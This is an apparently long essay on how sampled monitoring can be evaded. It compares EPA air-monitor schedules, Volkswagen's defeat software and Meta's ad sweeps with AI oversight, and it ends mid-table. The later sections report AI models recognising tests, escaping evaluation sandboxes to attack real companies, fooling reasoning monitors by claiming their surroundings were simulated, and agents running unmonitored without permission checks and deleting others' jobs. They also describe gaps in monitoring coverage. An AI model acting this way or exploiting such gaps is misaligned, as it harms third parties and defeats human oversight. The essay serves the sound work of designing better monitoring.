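The office recommended that the EPA restrict the calendar to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and regularly screen all sites against other measurements. The EPA agreed to both. It had already stopped posting the calendar in December 2024, and it promised a screening tool for fine particles by January 30, 2026. It also said that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the office.

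Taking the calendar offline may stop a factory manager from looking up the dates, but local governments would still know them because their technicians have to change the filters. Those governments' warnings are also the best evidence of coordination. Replacing the filters with continuous monitors solves more of the problem because it leaves no scheduled days off. This change is already under way, with intermittent sites falling from 58% of fine-particle sites in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

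Neither study proves that anyone cheated at a particular site. Zou's results are averages over many places, and wind carries pollution across county lines, so the gap in a single county is hard to interpret. The EPA Office of Inspector General said its results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

The evaluation comes closest to a specific case with a company that has plants in Texas and Oklahoma. Texas gave the company readings at five-minute intervals, and a news organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave the company's plant there similar access, but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. If the allegations are true, the company didn't need a sampling schedule because it could watch the measurements as they were taken.

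### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

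Volkswagen's software could recognize the test because the procedure was always the same. It used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs closely matched the federal test procedure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Choosing cars at random would not have helped, because regulators could have tested all 590,000 in the laboratory and passed every one.

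The cheating came to light because researchers used a different test. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, raised questions about the cars' emissions. The regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. There is no doubt that Volkswagen intended to cheat, whereas intent is uncertain in the case of the air monitors. Within a week of its first violation notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such devices.

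### What a secret schedule changes

Suppose a factory saves money each day it leaves its filters off, and inspectors visit one day in six. If the factory knows the schedule, it can leave the filters off whenever no visit is due and never get caught. Suppose instead that the inspectors roll a die each morning and visit only if it lands on six. They make the same number of visits on average, but the factory now has a one-in-six chance of getting caught each day the filters are off. The chance that *n* such days all go unseen is (5/6)ⁿ.

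| Dirty days | Known calendar | Secret die roll, perfect inspection | Secret die roll, inspection misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% unseen | 83% | 92% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 16% | 42% |
| 30 | 100% | 0.4% | 7% |

Secrecy makes a great difference to a factory that breaks the rules for a month but very little to one that breaks them once. The same holds for AI transcripts, where a realistic sampling rate may be far below one in six. If a provider reads one conversation in 1,000 at random, a person who has 30 harmful conversations has a 97% chance of escaping the sample. Random review at such rates can measure a common problem across all users, but it is a poor way to catch individuals.

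The calculation also assumes that each day's draw is independent of the others. If inspectors must make exactly five visits a month, a factory that has had its fifth by the 20th can switch off its filters for the rest of the month. Finally, the calculation assumes that the factory can't clean up between the inspector's arrival and the measurement.

Whether any of this deters a violation depends on the penalty. In the simplest model, breaking the rule doesn't pay if

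chance of detection × penalty > gain.

If a dirty day saves the factory $1,000 and the chance of detection is one in six, the penalty for each detected dirty day must exceed $6,000 to deter the factory. If the factory knows the inspection calendar, it can pick days when the chance of detection is zero, so no penalty is large enough.

The model assumes that the violator knows roughly how likely detection is and weighs that rationally against the gain. It also assumes that the inspector recognises the violation and that the penalty falls on whoever profited. Some of these assumptions are doubtful online. Someone who loses an account for misusing an AI system may be able to open another in minutes. In that case the penalty is close to zero, and even certain detection deters little.

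Random schedules also have practical drawbacks. Zou points out that filter monitors need so much fieldwork that visits at short notice may be unworkable, and that a random list drawn up at the start of the year might leak to local polluters. A public random draw can prove that nobody picked the dates, but it has to be held too late for anyone to act on the result. More frequent checks may be the simpler remedy. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was much smaller at sites monitored every third day, although it reappeared at those far from any daily monitor.

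### Searches that Meta knew regulators would run

A monitored party can foresee a check in other ways than by knowing its schedule. In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on both platforms, many with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

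Meta runs the Ad Library, a public database of its ads that can be searched by keyword. Its staff realised that regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well the company was dealing with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort, and none on the last four days. A prominent member of the ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule.

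Meta then adopted the method elsewhere, including in the United States, Europe and India. It used keyword lists for each country that were meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". The documents describe the aim as improving the "prevalence perception" of scams, and also describe making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading. Staff removed the scam ads from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library, so nobody could fall for them any more. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

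Deleting a scam ad is real enforcement. But suppose Meta's platforms carry 10,000 scam ads in a country, and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If Meta's staff run those searches and delete 990 of the ads, the regulators see a 99% fall, while the total has fallen by only 9.9%. Users are somewhat safer, but the regulators can no longer treat their searches as a rough sample of all scam ads, because those searches now cover the part that Meta cleaned most thoroughly.

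A regulator could get a better measurement by using search terms that Meta doesn't expect. If those searches also showed a 99% fall in scam ads, Stone's argument would hold. But the results might still understate how common scam ads are, because according to the documents Meta also had its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new search, a second screening that other ads did not get. A random sample of all the ads users saw would avoid both problems, but a regulator would need Meta's records to draw one.

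The fall in user reports is less dependent on the searches, though it depends on users noticing scams and reporting them. Counts of removed ads are harder to interpret. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). That number would rise if Meta enforced its rules better or if scammers posted more ads.

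On the available evidence, Meta's sweep was a permitted choice rather than manipulation. In the documents, staff wrote down whom they wanted to keep from finding the ads, which is much better evidence of purpose than anything in the air-monitor studies. But regulators had asked Meta to delete scam ads, and nothing in the Reuters account shows that running the searches broke a rule. The judgement would change if Meta had cited the clean searches to a regulator as proof that scams were rare, without mentioning how it had chosen what to delete.

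### Models that recognise a test

AI companies test a model before release by giving it artificial tasks, some of which give it an incentive to cheat or deceive its user. These tasks often have features that real work lacks, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If a model has learned to detect these features, it may behave differently in the test than in real use.

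OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. These signs don't prove that the model behaved better because it recognized the test. The comparison with Volkswagen is also limited, because engineers there wrote software to pass the test, whereas a model can learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it. In both cases, the test can mislead the people who rely on it.

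Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.28%. If the next version recognises 95% but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will drop to about 0.15%. The company could then report that it had halved the problem, although users would encounter as much misbehaviour as before. A model could also mistake a real computer system for part of an exercise, and might then do damage that it would otherwise have avoided.

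More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the figure, just as more laboratory runs wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen. The most direct evidence of how the model behaves when nothing suggests a test is a random sample of transcripts from real use. Evaluators could adapt Zou's comparison of monitored and unmonitored days by comparing tests with ordinary use. If a model misbehaves more often in real use than in tests of similar tasks, the tests understate how often it misbehaves. The tasks would have to be closely matched, though, since the air study was convincing largely because the monitored days differed from the others only in the monitoring.

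A technician who samples air with filters has to decide before the day begins whether to collect a sample, and anyone who learns of the decision can act on it. An AI provider that stores all its transcripts avoids this problem because it can draw the sample weeks later, when neither the model nor the user can change what happened. This works only if the model cannot detect any difference in the sampled conversations while they are taking place. An instruction that turned on extra logging for one conversation in 100, for example, could reveal the test to the model.

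The provider's staff should not be able to predict which days reviewers will sample. If the sample always came from the first week of a quarter, the company could run stricter filters that week or delay a risky update until the week after. This might be innocent, since engineers like to have things in order before a review. Reviewers should draw from the whole quarter, and the people who run the product should learn which days were sampled only after those days are over.

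Sampling from real use can't replace the tests altogether, because some of the most dangerous situations are so rare that a sample will probably miss them. If a model gets an opportunity to copy itself to an outside server in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 will contain no such conversation about 90% of the time. Evaluators have to create these situations themselves, and should report how often the model appeared to recognise them as tests. They can make the tests more realistic by starting from requests that users actually sent, with personal details removed. This is fairly easy for a single question and answer. For an agent that works for hours with a company's files and software, evaluators would have to imitate the company as well, and the model might notice any flaw in the imitation.

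## AI traffic that monitoring leaves out

An air monitor measures only the air around it, so it can run every day of the year and still miss the worst air in its county. State and local agencies in the United States largely decide where their monitors stand, and they face the consequences if the readings are too high. The economists Corbett Grainger, Andrew Schreiber and Wonjun Chang tested whether this affects where the monitors go, using satellite estimates to compare pollution at new monitor sites with pollution elsewhere. They found that agencies tended to avoid the hotspots. An agency may choose a cleaner site for innocent reasons, such as access to electricity or a landowner's consent. Whatever the reason, the hotspot is then outside the sampling frame, and the agency won't find it by taking more readings at its existing monitors.

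An AI company can have hotspots too, such as a test environment or a contractor platform where nobody reads the transcripts. Anthropic's are the best documented because the company published accounts of several of its failures in the summer of 2026.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's search missed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. On July 23, Anthropic staff began searching the transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.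 The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

By the next day they had found three incidents across six runs. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environments of Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

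All of these were tests of models without their usual safeguards, and no customer was involved. Six runs in 141,006 is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude attacks strangers in ordinary use.

In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Because the search had missed these transcripts, the July announcement dated the earliest incidents to April, three months after this one.

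Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of agents started by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that had them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

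This is much better evidence than the July result, and the scan's detection of all four known incidents counts in its favour. That test was fairly easy, though, because the scan's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a different set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. An unknown incident with equally persuasive reasoning might have passed through the second stage of the big search undetected for the same reason.

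Routine monitoring had not caught any of the four incidents. In its August 31 post, Anthropic wrote that its spring security work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not give the sampling rate. If the rate were 1%, the review would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July.

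### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026 disclosed a larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers that look for dangerous biology did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the company's most capable models and rate their answers to help train them. These models normally run with the classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for a safeguarded biology task or when the model produces a harmful answer.

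The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. A software setting intended only for internal use stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged, so nothing from these platforms reached a reviewer.

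The contractor platforms produced no biology flags during those eleven months. Working monitoring could not have produced that result, which can look like good news, because some contractors were assigned to test the model by asking for dangerous material. A company can catch this kind of failure by sending a few forbidden test requests through every channel each week and checking that the flags arrive.

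Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could go back and search them. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period, with these results:

| Flagged as high risk | Transcripts | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
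| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument is reasonable because planning a biological weapon would probably take far more than a few exchanges.

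According to The Next Web, a footnote in the Risk Report acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions would have looked like everyone else's in the red-teaming group, and staff read only 30 of the group's 378 transcripts. If 20 of the 378 had come from a malicious person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 20 about 18% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken a small team perhaps a week or two.

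Anthropic also corrected the safety assessment in its first Risk Report, which it published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. The report had left out the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons during that period as "low" instead of "very low". It wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In February, it had apparently assessed the risk correctly for the traffic it knew about.

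Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure involving contractors. In April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which is a password for software, and used models they were not authorized to use. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. It was accessible this way for about two weeks and ran without biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off this access the day it learned of it.

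### The agent that deleted other people's jobs

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, describes an incident that involved unmonitored AI agents. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that held very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI. Old instructions made the agent start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and those weren't monitored either. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing tasks that people had set running on the cluster.

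Anthropic thinks the agent meant to remove only its own jobs and removed other people's by accident. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges that it can't confirm it because no monitoring record exists. With the contractor platforms, Anthropic had lost the flags but kept the transcripts, so it could repeat the check a year later with a better model. Here it had neither flags nor transcripts, so people can only guess the agent's intent from the damage.

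New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. But as of the Risk Report, monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters, and Anthropic said it was working on this. The missing log may have begun as an oversight, but Anthropic knows about the remaining gaps, so how quickly it closes them now depends on its priorities.

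A rival's announcement, an evaluator's request, a tip and a pile of deleted jobs led to the discoveries in these cases. These are only the failures that routine monitoring missed, and it may well have worked on other occasions. Still, each began where monitoring coverage was thin or absent.

### How much internal traffic Anthropic reads

The Risk Report also describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, with sampling rates, which companies rarely publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, quotes the passage. Two Claude models read transcripts after the event. Opus 4.6 reads only what the working model wrote, while Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt. Both cover most internal users, at different rates for different kinds of traffic:

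| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Common coding agents, where a tool call might have a serious effect | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
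| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Whatever Opus 4.6 has flagged | Prompt and output | All |
| Some uses other than coding | Nothing | None |

Much of this is sensible, because an agent that can delete files deserves more attention than one that drafts an email, and separate strata let the company focus where mistakes would do more damage. But nobody can simply add up the harmful transcripts found in each stratum, because the sampling rates differ. One found at a sampling rate of 25% represents about four in its whole stratum, and one found at 0.02% represents about 5,000.

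After the two monitors run, a second stage removes common false alarms and summarises what is left, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tested cases it also discarded most of the real problems. He thinks this is tolerable if the losses are roughly random, but a serious weakness if a model could learn which kinds of misbehaviour the stage discards.

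He also objects to leaving out steps in which a model uses no tools on the assumption that they can't be dangerous. A model could use such steps to make plans or persuade someone, so he would give every output at least a small random chance of review. Anthropic's sample of 0.02% of all traffic partly does this, but its inconsistent coverage makes it hard to rely on. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When the company asked Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model to guess the most important weaknesses, neither mentioned these. That is only mildly reassuring, because a model that meant to exploit a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

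According to ai.rud.is, all of the cyber incidents behind the Risk Report's higher estimate of misalignment risk happened in the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%. This claim is probably wrong, or at least unproven. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) confirms that the estimate rose from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, but it doesn't mention a sampling rate. Neither do Anthropic's posts of July 30 and August 31.

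The claim is also hard to reconcile with where the incidents took place. The blog names a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as the main cause. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July and saw models act against real targets in ten of the runs. Those were the institute's runs, while the 0.2% applies to Anthropic's internal traffic. The incidents found in July could be part of that traffic only if Anthropic counts evaluations in a partner's environment as internal API traffic, but its August post says the internal monitoring work had missed evaluations.

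If the claim were true for the July incidents, it would help explain why nobody noticed them sooner. A monitor that read 0.2% of the 141,006 runs would have read about 282, with roughly a 1% chance of including any of the six that went wrong. But if those six were in a stratum that nobody read, that would explain the delay just as well.

The rates are as of July 15, 2026. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models.

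### Disclosures by other companies

These accounts contain no evidence of manipulation. Anthropic made configuration errors, relied on a search that turned out to be incomplete, and left some traffic unmonitored. It published the results, including several that embarrassed it. Mowshowitz, who criticises many of the Risk Report's arguments, points out that much of this disclosure was voluntary and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad.

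OpenAI's July 21 announcement is comparably serious, and it prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI has also disclosed the size of one gap in its own monitoring, which missed under 0.1% of its staff's coding-agent traffic. The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable to the Risk Report about its own safeguards. If that is right, Google has not, and readers cannot tell from its silence whether its monitoring is better or worse than Anthropic's.

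Ranking the companies by the number of incidents they have disclosed would be misleading, because that number depends on how much each company searched. Anthropic's total went from zero to three to four in a few weeks because it kept looking, and a company that never searched its old evaluations would still report zero. It makes more sense to compare how much each company searched before comparing what it found.

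Anthropic also selects which failures to publish. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review a draft of the Risk Report, and published the review. The Next Web reports that the review criticized the company for blacking out an entire incident, one of the most informative about model alignment, when it could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. There may be good security reasons for the redaction, but readers can't judge them, and so can't tell whether the published failures are typical.

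### Why not read everything?

It may seem odd that AI companies sample at all, since a computer can read every transcript they have stored, whereas a factory inspector can't stand at every pipe all day.

Providers don't have a capable model read every transcript, partly because of the cost. A long agent transcript can run to hundreds of pages, and reading it takes a lot of computing power. If a careful reading cost five cents, Anthropic would have paid $24 million to have Claude read all 481 million transcripts, compared with $460,000 for the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out. However, the careful reader can catch what the cheaper first scan misses only if the provider also sends it a random sample of the transcripts that the scan rejected.

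False alarms are often a bigger obstacle than computing power. If 100 of 10 million transcripts show serious harm, a good monitor might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag only 0.5% of the rest. That would still produce about 50,000 false alarms, more than 500 for every real case it catches. Researchers who read 50 a week would need about 19 years to review them. A second filter as strong as the one Mowshowitz describes would leave a manageable number of false alarms, about 270. But if it also discarded more than half of the real cases the monitor caught, fewer than 45 of the original 100 would reach a person.

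Reading a random 1% of the transcripts would also reduce the false alarms to about 500, but it would probably leave 99 of the 100 harmful transcripts unread.

False alarms also make a service worse for users when a classifier acts on them immediately. In Anthropic's Fable 5, a request that sets off the biology classifier goes to a less capable model. Anthropic accepts this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Few people would accept the same for minor harms, and a company that wants to avoid annoying customers may prefer to review a sample of traffic later.

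People tell AI systems about their illnesses and their marriages, and many would object to one of the provider's employees reading any of it. A random sample almost guarantees that employees will read innocent conversations. A classifier that scans everything and shows employees only the suspicious cases may expose less private information, even though it covers more conversations. But software still reads every conversation, and an employer or a government could later use the same software to look for something else.

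For customers with zero data retention, the provider can run a classifier while it processes each request, but it can't recheck the request later with a better one. If the contractors' conversations had been under the same terms, Anthropic could never have repaired its eleven-month gap, which is one of the better arguments for keeping transcripts for a limited time. According to ai.rud.is, the Risk Report gives another: attackers have taken over customers' accounts or keys and used them against those customers, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The blog also predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave over the new retention rules. If they do, their traffic will move to a provider that keeps less, and Anthropic's figures may improve even though no one is safer.

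Finally, developers can't see how their models are used when other people run them on their own machines. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. The developer receives no transcripts and may not know how many copies are in use. According to ai.rud.is, one such model, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. Whether or not that is right, someone who expects a monitored service to refuse or report a request can use an open-weight model instead. A fall in misuse on monitored services could therefore mean that there is less misuse overall or that it has moved elsewhere.

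### A published coverage statement

US Representative Greg Casar sent Anthropic questions about its July announcement, and in a follow-up letter his office listed those the company had failed to answer fully. They included which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. The second question can't be answered without the first, because Anthropic could only rule out incidents in transcripts that somebody had searched.

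Even a careful reader like Mowshowitz misread 141,006 as the number of runs in which Claude had open internet access. Anthropic had written only that Claude could have obtained access in those runs.

A coverage statement would prevent much of this confusion. It is a table, published along with any figure about harm, that lists every stratum of an AI system's use, how much traffic it contains and what share of it the monitors read. The strata that nobody reads belong in it too, with a rate of zero. For an invented provider, one month might look like this:

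| Stratum | Transcripts | Share read | Harmful ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 40 million | 25% | 200 | 800 |
| Other use of tools | 10 million | 0.2% | 4 | 2,000 |
| Conversations without tools | 45 million | 0.02% | 1 | 5,000 |
| Contractor platforms | 5 million | 0% | – | Unknown |
| Downloaded copies | Unknown | 0% | – | Unknown |

The table shows that coding agents probably account for about a tenth of the harm in the strata that the monitors cover. It also shows that the largest estimate, 5,000, rests on a single transcript and could easily be several times too high or too low. The obvious next step for this provider is to read more of the conversations without tools. Without the table, the provider could truthfully announce that its monitors had found 205 harmful transcripts among 100 million, 98% of them from coding agents, and readers would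 have reason to think that the conversations without tools needed less attention.

Anthropic's Risk Report already contains part of such a statement. But the passage Mowshowitz quotes gives rates without volumes, so an outsider can't work out what share of all internal traffic the monitors read. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from agent software reaches the monitor that sees both prompt and output, which helps with only one group of strata.

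Publishing the sampling rates could show people who want to misuse a model, and perhaps the model itself, which traffic nobody checks. Anthropic described its monitoring's specific weaknesses only in an unredacted version of the Risk Report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. Withholding seems right for details such as a trick that switches a monitor off. The rates for broad strata are less sensitive, and a provider can make them safer to publish by reading a random share of each stratum. Knowing that monitors read one in 500 of their conversations doesn't help people much if they can't tell which one, but knowing that nobody reads contractor chats helps them a great deal. A provider that would be embarrassed to publish a rate of zero has a good reason to start sampling that traffic.

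Companies may also regard their traffic volumes as trade secrets. They could round the numbers, or publish each stratum's share of the total instead of transcript counts, and readers could still see how much the monitors covered.

A harder problem is that a company can list only the strata it knows about. In February 2026 Anthropic would have left the contractor platforms out of its coverage statement, as it did from its Risk Report, and in July it would have left out the missing set of evaluations. The total therefore has to come from somewhere other than the monitoring system. A provider's servers, for instance, can count how much text its models generate, for billing or capacity planning, without storing the text. If the servers produced 100 billion words in a month and the listed strata account for 94 billion, the provider knows that 6 billion words are missing and can start looking for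 them. This comparison would probably have revealed the agents that deleted the jobs, because a model still runs on servers when its activity isn't logged.

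## What a sample can show, and how to test one that was handed over

Even if a provider lists all its traffic and draws its sample honestly, reviewers may miss a rare harm by chance. If they read a random share *r* of the transcripts, each harmful one has a chance of 1 − *r* of escaping. If there are *k* harmful ones, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ.

| Share read | 1 harmful transcript | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
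|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

There must be about 3/*r* cases of a harm for a random sample at rate *r* to have a 95% chance of including at least one. That is 300 cases at a sampling rate of 1% and 1,500 at 0.2%. Random sampling at low rates is therefore a bad way to notice the first few cases of a new harm. If a single case could be a catastrophe, the provider needs a monitor that looks for it in all traffic.

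### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen transcripts and none is harmful. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper 95% bound, and a higher prevalence would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Other confidence levels change only the numerator, so the 99% bound is about 4.6/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility in confidence level for small medical trials.

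A provider whose reviewers read 3,000 transcripts and found no serious harm can rule out a prevalence above about 0.1%. If it handles 100 million conversations a month, up to 100,000 of them could still be harmful. To rule out a prevalence above one in 100,000, the reviewers would have to read 300,000 transcripts.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits the rule to samples of more than 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For transcripts, the formula can include an adjustment for harm that reviewers miss. If they recognise only half of the harmful transcripts they read, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

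The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that in drug safety, the rule can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more frequent than it is. A provider that finds no harm in 100 transcripts gets a bound of 3%, and one that finds none in 100,000 gets 0.003%. The first provider's service may be just as safe, but the provider has much less evidence that it is.

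Finding no harm is more informative when reviewers have read nearly everything. *Missing data as data* gives the example that if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, we can be more confident that burglary is rare than if only 10% have answered. By the first formula, if reviewers read a random 10% of a set of transcripts and find no harm, as many as 28 harmful ones could plausibly remain in the set. If they read 99% and find none, it would be surprising if even one remained.

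### Calls and runs

A sampling rate means little unless we know what counts as one record. An AI agent working on a long task may call its model 500 times, and a provider can store the whole run as one record or each call as a separate one. At 0.2%, the rate at which Anthropic reads some of its internal traffic, a monitor would have a 1 in 500 chance of drawing a run stored as one record. If it sampled the calls separately, it would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one of them (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

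On average, the monitor reads the same number of calls either way. Separate sampling spreads them over many more runs, but the monitor then usually sees one of a run's 500 calls. If the agent deleted a customer's files in five of those calls, the chance of drawing one of the five is 1%, and the other 495 might look like ordinary work.

A provider can have both advantages if the monitor reads the entire run whenever any of its calls is drawn. This requires more reading and over-represents long runs. A run of 500 calls is then about 316 times as likely to enter the sample as a run of one call, so the provider has to give long runs less weight when it estimates prevalence.

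The unit also matters for the 3/*n* rule, which assumes that each record is a separate draw. Suppose reviewers pick six runs, read all 500 calls in each, and find no harm. Treating the 3,000 calls as separate draws would give an upper bound of 0.1%. But the reviewers drew only six runs, and six harmless runs would not be surprising even if 39% of all runs contained harm.

### Reading more of the flagged transcripts

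Because harm is rare, reviewers who read at random spend nearly all their time on innocent conversations. Stratified sampling avoids this if the provider treats the flagged transcripts as one stratum and the rest as another, and samples the flagged ones at a much higher rate. With *x* harmful transcripts found in each stratum and a share *r* of it read, the weighted total is

estimated total = *x*₁/*r*₁ + *x*₂/*r*₂ + …

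Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of a million transcripts. Reviewers read half of the flagged transcripts and find 400 harmful ones, so they estimate 800 among all those flagged. They also read 10,000 of the other 998,000, about 1%, and find two harmful ones, so they estimate about 200 among the unflagged. The estimated total is 1,000, a prevalence of 0.1%. Someone who ignored the different sampling rates would divide 402 by the 11,000 transcripts read and report 3.7%.

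If the reviewers had read 11,000 transcripts purely at random, they would have found about 11 harmful ones, and their estimate of the total would typically have been off by about 300. With the same amount of reading split between the two strata, the typical error is about 140.

Most of that remaining error comes from the two harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. The count could easily have been one or five, and the 95% interval for the unflagged stratum runs from about 25 to 720. A provider can narrow the interval by treating transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold as a third stratum and reading more of them.

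Many providers would want to skip the unflagged stratum, where 10,000 transcripts produced two cases. Their estimate would then be 800 instead of 1,000, and the size of that error would change whenever the monitor did. If the previous version caught 40% of the harm and the new one catches 80%, an estimate based on flags alone doubles from 400 to 800 while the true total stays at 1,000, so anyone comparing the two figures would think that misuse had doubled.

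### Eight times as many banned accounts

Something like this may have happened to the most widely available figure on misuse of Claude. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million. The earlier figures, which Anthropic and Anthropic published in 2025, went down before they went up:

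| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
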